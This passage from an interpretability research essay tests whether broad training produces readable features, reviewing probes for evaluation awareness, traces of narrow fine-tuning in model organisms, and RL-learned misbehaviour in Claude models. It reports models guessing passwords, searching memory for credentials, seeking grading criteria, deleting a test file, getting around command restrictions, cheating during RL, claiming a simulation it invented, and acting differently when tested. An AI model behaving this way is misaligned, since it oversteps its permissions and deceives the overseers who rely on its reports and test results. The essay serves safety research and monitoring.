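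Researchers could test this prediction properly with OLMo, because its training data is public. They could choose a hundred pairs of properties and count how often the training text contains both properties, only the first, only the second, or neither. For each pair, they would train a probe for the first property on texts without the second, then test the probe on texts with the second, repeating this in several separately trained models. If probes worked no better for pairs with all four combinations than for pairs with a missing one, the prediction would be wrong. The two groups of pairs would need similar overall frequencies, since frequency alone explained much of CLIP's performance on new combinations of objects.

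### Being evaluated and looking like a test

The same theorems imply that properties that always occur together will stay merged, as the coin and the end of the level apparently did for CoinRun agents. In language models, one candidate is the pair "this is an evaluation" and "this looks like an evaluation". This pair is important because if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The two properties usually occur together. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) cites earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues in which test prompts were typically longer and more structured than real users' prompts.

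Heidari and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts from a study by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, the model was told in one prompt that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a direction, then scored new prompts by the position of their activations along it. At each model's best layer, a real user's prompt scored closer to the real-user end than a benchmark prompt in over 70% of random comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. But the benchmark prompts also looked different from the real users' prompts, so the direction may represent that difference rather than evaluation awareness.

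Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tried to separate evaluation awareness from format sensitivity in Llama 3.1 8B. She collected four groups of prompts, covering test questions and real requests in both benchmark and casual formats. To get real requests in a benchmark format, she had another language model rewrite users' questions as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. She trained one probe on the two usual groups, benchmark questions and casual requests, and another on all four.

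| Prompts | Labelled "evaluation" by the usual probe | Labelled "evaluation" by the four-group probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the format. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on it.

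The four-group probe may have succeeded by learning which dataset each prompt came from, rather than because the model separates purpose from format. Such a separation would count against the prediction, but the probe's success doesn't establish it. The activations have thousands of dimensions, so the averages of four groups will generally not lie in one plane. A flat boundary can divide four such points in any way, even a meaningless one, such as benchmark questions and casual requests on one side and the other two groups on the other. Training a probe on that meaningless division would be a useful control. Another reason for doubt is that neither of Devbunova's probes labelled any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluations.

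Anthropic has evidence from much larger models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses an activation verbaliser, a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. In one test, the model refused a simulated user's request for help buying enriched uranium. Its reply didn't mention a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos 5 also showed significant evaluation awareness, which it did not always put into words. Heidari and colleagues also cite reports of evaluation awareness in models from Google and OpenAI.

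The conversations in Anthropic's examples were tests, so a model with one merged feature for "looks like a test" would produce the same readings. It would also produce them for a real person in distress whose messages resembled a test scenario. To tell whether a model has this merged feature, researchers would need to compare tests with real conversations that look like them.

RL alone can't supply the missing contrast, because a grader scores every episode. Claude Mythos 5.1 often wrote about graders during RL even when its prompts didn't mention one. Anthropic found this in most long software tasks at the start of RL, and the rate changed little afterwards. The model had probably learned to associate tasks with graders earlier, from text or from previous stages of training.

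These directions can affect behaviour, whatever they represent. When Anthropic suppressed three directions related to evaluation awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview, the model less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with users who wanted to cause harm. In smaller models, Heidari and colleagues found that pushing activations towards the evaluation side made models mention tests more. Yet the direction hardly predicted whether a model would mention a test in response to an individual prompt. In four of the six models, the correlation was no higher than for random directions.

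A developer could test this prediction by training two copies of a model, one with evaluations and real requests in all the same formats, and the other with each in its usual formats only. Researchers would then train probes on many datasets and test them on new ones, to check that the probes don't just recognize particular datasets. If the second copy separated purpose from format just as well as the first, the prediction would be wrong.

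### Narrow fine-tuning can be easy to detect

The "only if" half of the diversity hypothesis suggests that behaviour learned in a few narrow settings will depend on less readable features than behaviour learned broadly. Research on fine-tuned models seems at first to show the opposite.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to behave unusually. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some had learned to give harmful advice, and one had learned to express a love of cats. The underlying models had 1 to 32 billion parameters.

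The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations:

δ = average of (*h*_finetuned − *h*_original).

They then inserted δ into a simple prompt to see which words it made the model predict. They also added δ to the model's activations while the model generated text. For a model trained on false baking advice, the predicted words included "culinary", and adding δ to the activations made the model write recipes in reply to unrelated requests.

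A language-model agent that had these results and could question the models up to five times identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the results gave detailed descriptions for 30% of the organisms, and the agent without them did so for 1%.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by always representing cakes. To check this, they replaced the part of each activation that lay along δ with the original model's value:

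*h*′ = *P* *h*_original + (*I* − *P*) *h*_finetuned, with *P* = δδᵀ/‖δ‖².

This made three fine-tuned models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text. The third became slightly worse at this, about as much as it did when the researchers made the same replacement along unrelated directions.

More varied training data weakened the trace. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened it considerably, and when there were as many web texts as fine-tuning documents, no agent scored above 2 out of 5 on average. In one Llama model, 4,000 web texts removed the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Broad conversational training left little or no trace.

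### A readable change is not a readable feature

These results describe the difference between two models, while the diversity hypothesis is about features inside one model. A person should be able to describe the activity of those features and predict it across inputs.

Suppose narrow fine-tuning adds the same vector, of length 1, to the activations for every text. The average difference is that vector, and it may be easy to read as "cake". But it would be useless as a feature, because it is equally active for recipes and tax law. Now suppose broad fine-tuning adds a hundred features at right angles to one another, each active at strength 1 in a different 1% of texts. Each feature could be perfectly readable on its own, but it has a strength of only 0.01 in the average difference, which is a vector of length 0.1 that mixes a hundred topics. The average difference is therefore much harder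 to read after broad fine-tuning, even though the features are better.

So narrow training can leave an obvious trace even when the model's features aren't readable, and mixing in other data can hide that trace without making the features worse. The work on traces therefore neither confirms nor refutes the prediction about narrow training. It shows that easily detecting a behaviour in a specially trained model is weak evidence that researchers could detect the same behaviour in a frontier model.

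### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods more systematically, using 61 model organisms built from two models with about a billion parameters each. Each organism had one of three quirks: believing eight false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts.

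They used seven training methods for each quirk. Six added the quirk to a finished model through example conversations, synthetic documents or pairs of preferred and rejected answers, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, more realistic method repeated an original stage of the model's training on preferred and rejected answers, with under 2.5% of the data altered or added to include the quirk.

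A quirk that shows up more often is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted training until the seven versions of each quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks with four methods: an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), steering, and two methods that translate activations into likely words.

The realistic method gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering for every quirk and both underlying models. The exception was that the realistic version of the Italian-food quirk wasn't especially hard to read with the logit lens, one of the word-based methods.

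Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "student" models on the outputs of models with quirks. Students whose teachers had learned quirks through training were much harder to interpret than models trained directly to have the quirks, although they showed the quirks about as often.

| Models | Average success of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, realistic method only | 10.8% |
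| Students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained on preferred and rejected answers | 5.6% |

A student model can be trained on a narrow set of conversations and still be hard to interpret, so narrowness alone doesn't explain the traces. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the usual fine-tuning data contributes to them, and that student models aren't exposed to this style because they train on their teachers' ordinary writing.

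Unrelated data didn't reliably hide the quirks, which conflicts with the earlier study. Across eight comparisons using oracles, it lowered success substantially in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. It lowered success by 17.4 percentage points on average for students of teachers trained on example conversations, but raised it by 9.8 points for students of teachers trained on synthetic documents. Part of the conflict could come from the data. Duplicates made up about 36% of the source that supplied most of the unrelated examples, so the mixtures were less varied than the researchers intended. The studies also differed in that Minder and colleagues let the strength of the false beliefs fall as they added data, while Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of each quirk roughly constant.

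One result supports the distinction between changes and features. When oracles could compare a model with its earlier version, their success on the Italian-food quirk varied greatly between training methods, but without that comparison it was roughly the same for all methods. The training method therefore seems to have affected the visibility of the change more than the readability of the resulting model. However, this was clear for only one quirk, and the models were far smaller than frontier systems.

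### Behaviour learned in reinforcement learning

Frontier models offer a more natural example of narrow training. A small share of Claude Mythos 5.1's computer tasks began with a login screen but gave no password, so the model could earn rewards by guessing common ones. Anthropic then tested it on similar tasks that had not had this flaw in training. The model tried to guess a password every time, and in about 20% of attempts it took more extreme measures. All the other Claude models in the test also guessed every time, so the flawed tasks may not be the only cause.

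Anthropic looked for the internal causes of similar behaviour in Mythos Preview. Researchers cut off transcripts just before the model misbehaved, then had both the pretrained and final models continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and overstepped instructions more often than the pretrained model, but was slightly less likely to deceive or take destructive actions. The researchers struggled to link these changes to particular representations, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training. In some cases, a simple search of the training data for key phrases worked better, because it found examples in which closely related behaviour had been rewarded. Anthropic concluded that such data may explain at least some of the changes better than a general internal mechanism.

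We would expect this if narrowly rewarded behaviour doesn't create general features. But Anthropic didn't compare it with broadly learned behaviour, so the difficulty could apply to both kinds.

Some readable features were active during misbehaviour. For example, features labelled "security bypass" and "snooping and stealthy investigation" became active when Mythos Preview got around a restriction on running commands. Minder and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in which features for different personas controlled the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on narrowly harmful data. Narrow training may therefore use readable features that pretraining already produced, without adding any of its own. That would weaken the prediction for frontier models, which start RL with many such features.

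Researchers could test this directly by rewarding the same new behaviour in 5 environments for one copy of a model and in 500 for another. Both copies would train for the same number of episodes, with the behaviour occurring equally often. The researchers would identify the features that cause the behaviour in each copy without comparing it to an earlier version. People would then describe each feature and predict its activity in new environments. If their predictions were just as accurate for the copy trained in 5 environments, narrow training would not have made the features less readable.

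### Neurons and dictionary features

The superposition argument suggests that broader training won't make single neurons more readable, even if it improves the features that SAEs find. In the study of nine vision models, training on 400 million images gave no clear benefit for single units, which supports the prediction about neurons.

A meaningful test on language models has to use layers with a privileged basis, because in other layers a single coordinate has no special role, however diverse the training data are.

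The evidence for better SAE features is weaker. In vision models, SAE features from broadly trained networks were less readable than those from networks trained on labelled photographs. Szablewski and colleagues tried SAEs on their organisms, but got so little useful signal that they left them out of their main results. In Mythos Preview, the verbaliser seemed to detect awareness of a grader while the model deleted a test file, with references to a grader at about 10% of tokens. Anthropic found no SAE feature for this awareness and suspected that its SAEs were too small to have learned one. It didn't test whether the apparent awareness affected the model's behaviour, and the verbaliser could be wrong.

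A controlled experiment would train identical language models on equal amounts of text from 1, 10 and 100 subjects, with one subject common to all three. Researchers would train an SAE on each model's activations, using the same texts for every model. They would then score neurons and SAE features by how well descriptions predict their activity on new text from the common subject, with randomly weighted models as a baseline. If neurons became more readable as the number of subjects grew, the prediction would be wrong. If neither neurons nor SAE features became more readable, the prediction about neurons would hold, but SAEs would show no benefit from diverse training.

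### What laboratories can explain so far

Laboratories have begun to use interpretability to assess new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was Anthropic's first to include mechanistic interpretability methods. Anthropic has since tried using activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs to investigate a model's behaviour. Attribution graphs trace how features influence one another and the model's output.

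For Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored SAE features during RL. Researchers chose features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, then flagged transcripts where a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% of a reference sample. Another model grouped the transcripts and discarded uninteresting groups, such as ones where Mythos Preview was only reading about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying groups. The monitoring found real problems, including a case where Mythos Preview searched for files that contained the grading criteria. But it can only find concepts that the researchers thought to include and the SAE had learned.

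A label can accurately describe when a feature is active without predicting what happens when researchers amplify it. In one transcript, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Suppressing a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model do the task by ordinary means. Amplifying the feature also reduced the searching, because the model more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused.

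Anthropic gave an AI investigator descriptions of Claude Mythos 5.1's activations and asked it to find places where they differed from what the model wrote. In one case, the model wrote that it had simulated a game, but the descriptions indicated that its activations represented the results as invented. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning.

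These case studies don't measure how much of a model's behaviour its known features explain. For instance, the 10% figure is the share of tokens in one transcript where the verbaliser's description seemed to refer to a grader. A useful estimate would require testing how well the known features predict what the model does next, on a random sample of ordinary behaviour.

No laboratory appears to have published a comparison of large models' features by breadth of training. Anthropic has compared pretrained models with their final versions, but these differ in training objective and amount of training as well as in breadth. Anthropic has also compared how often successive Claude models cheat during RL. Because each model trained on a different mix of environments, Anthropic repeated some of these comparisons using only the environments the models shared. The same approach could work for features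 if a laboratory also recorded how varied each model's training was.
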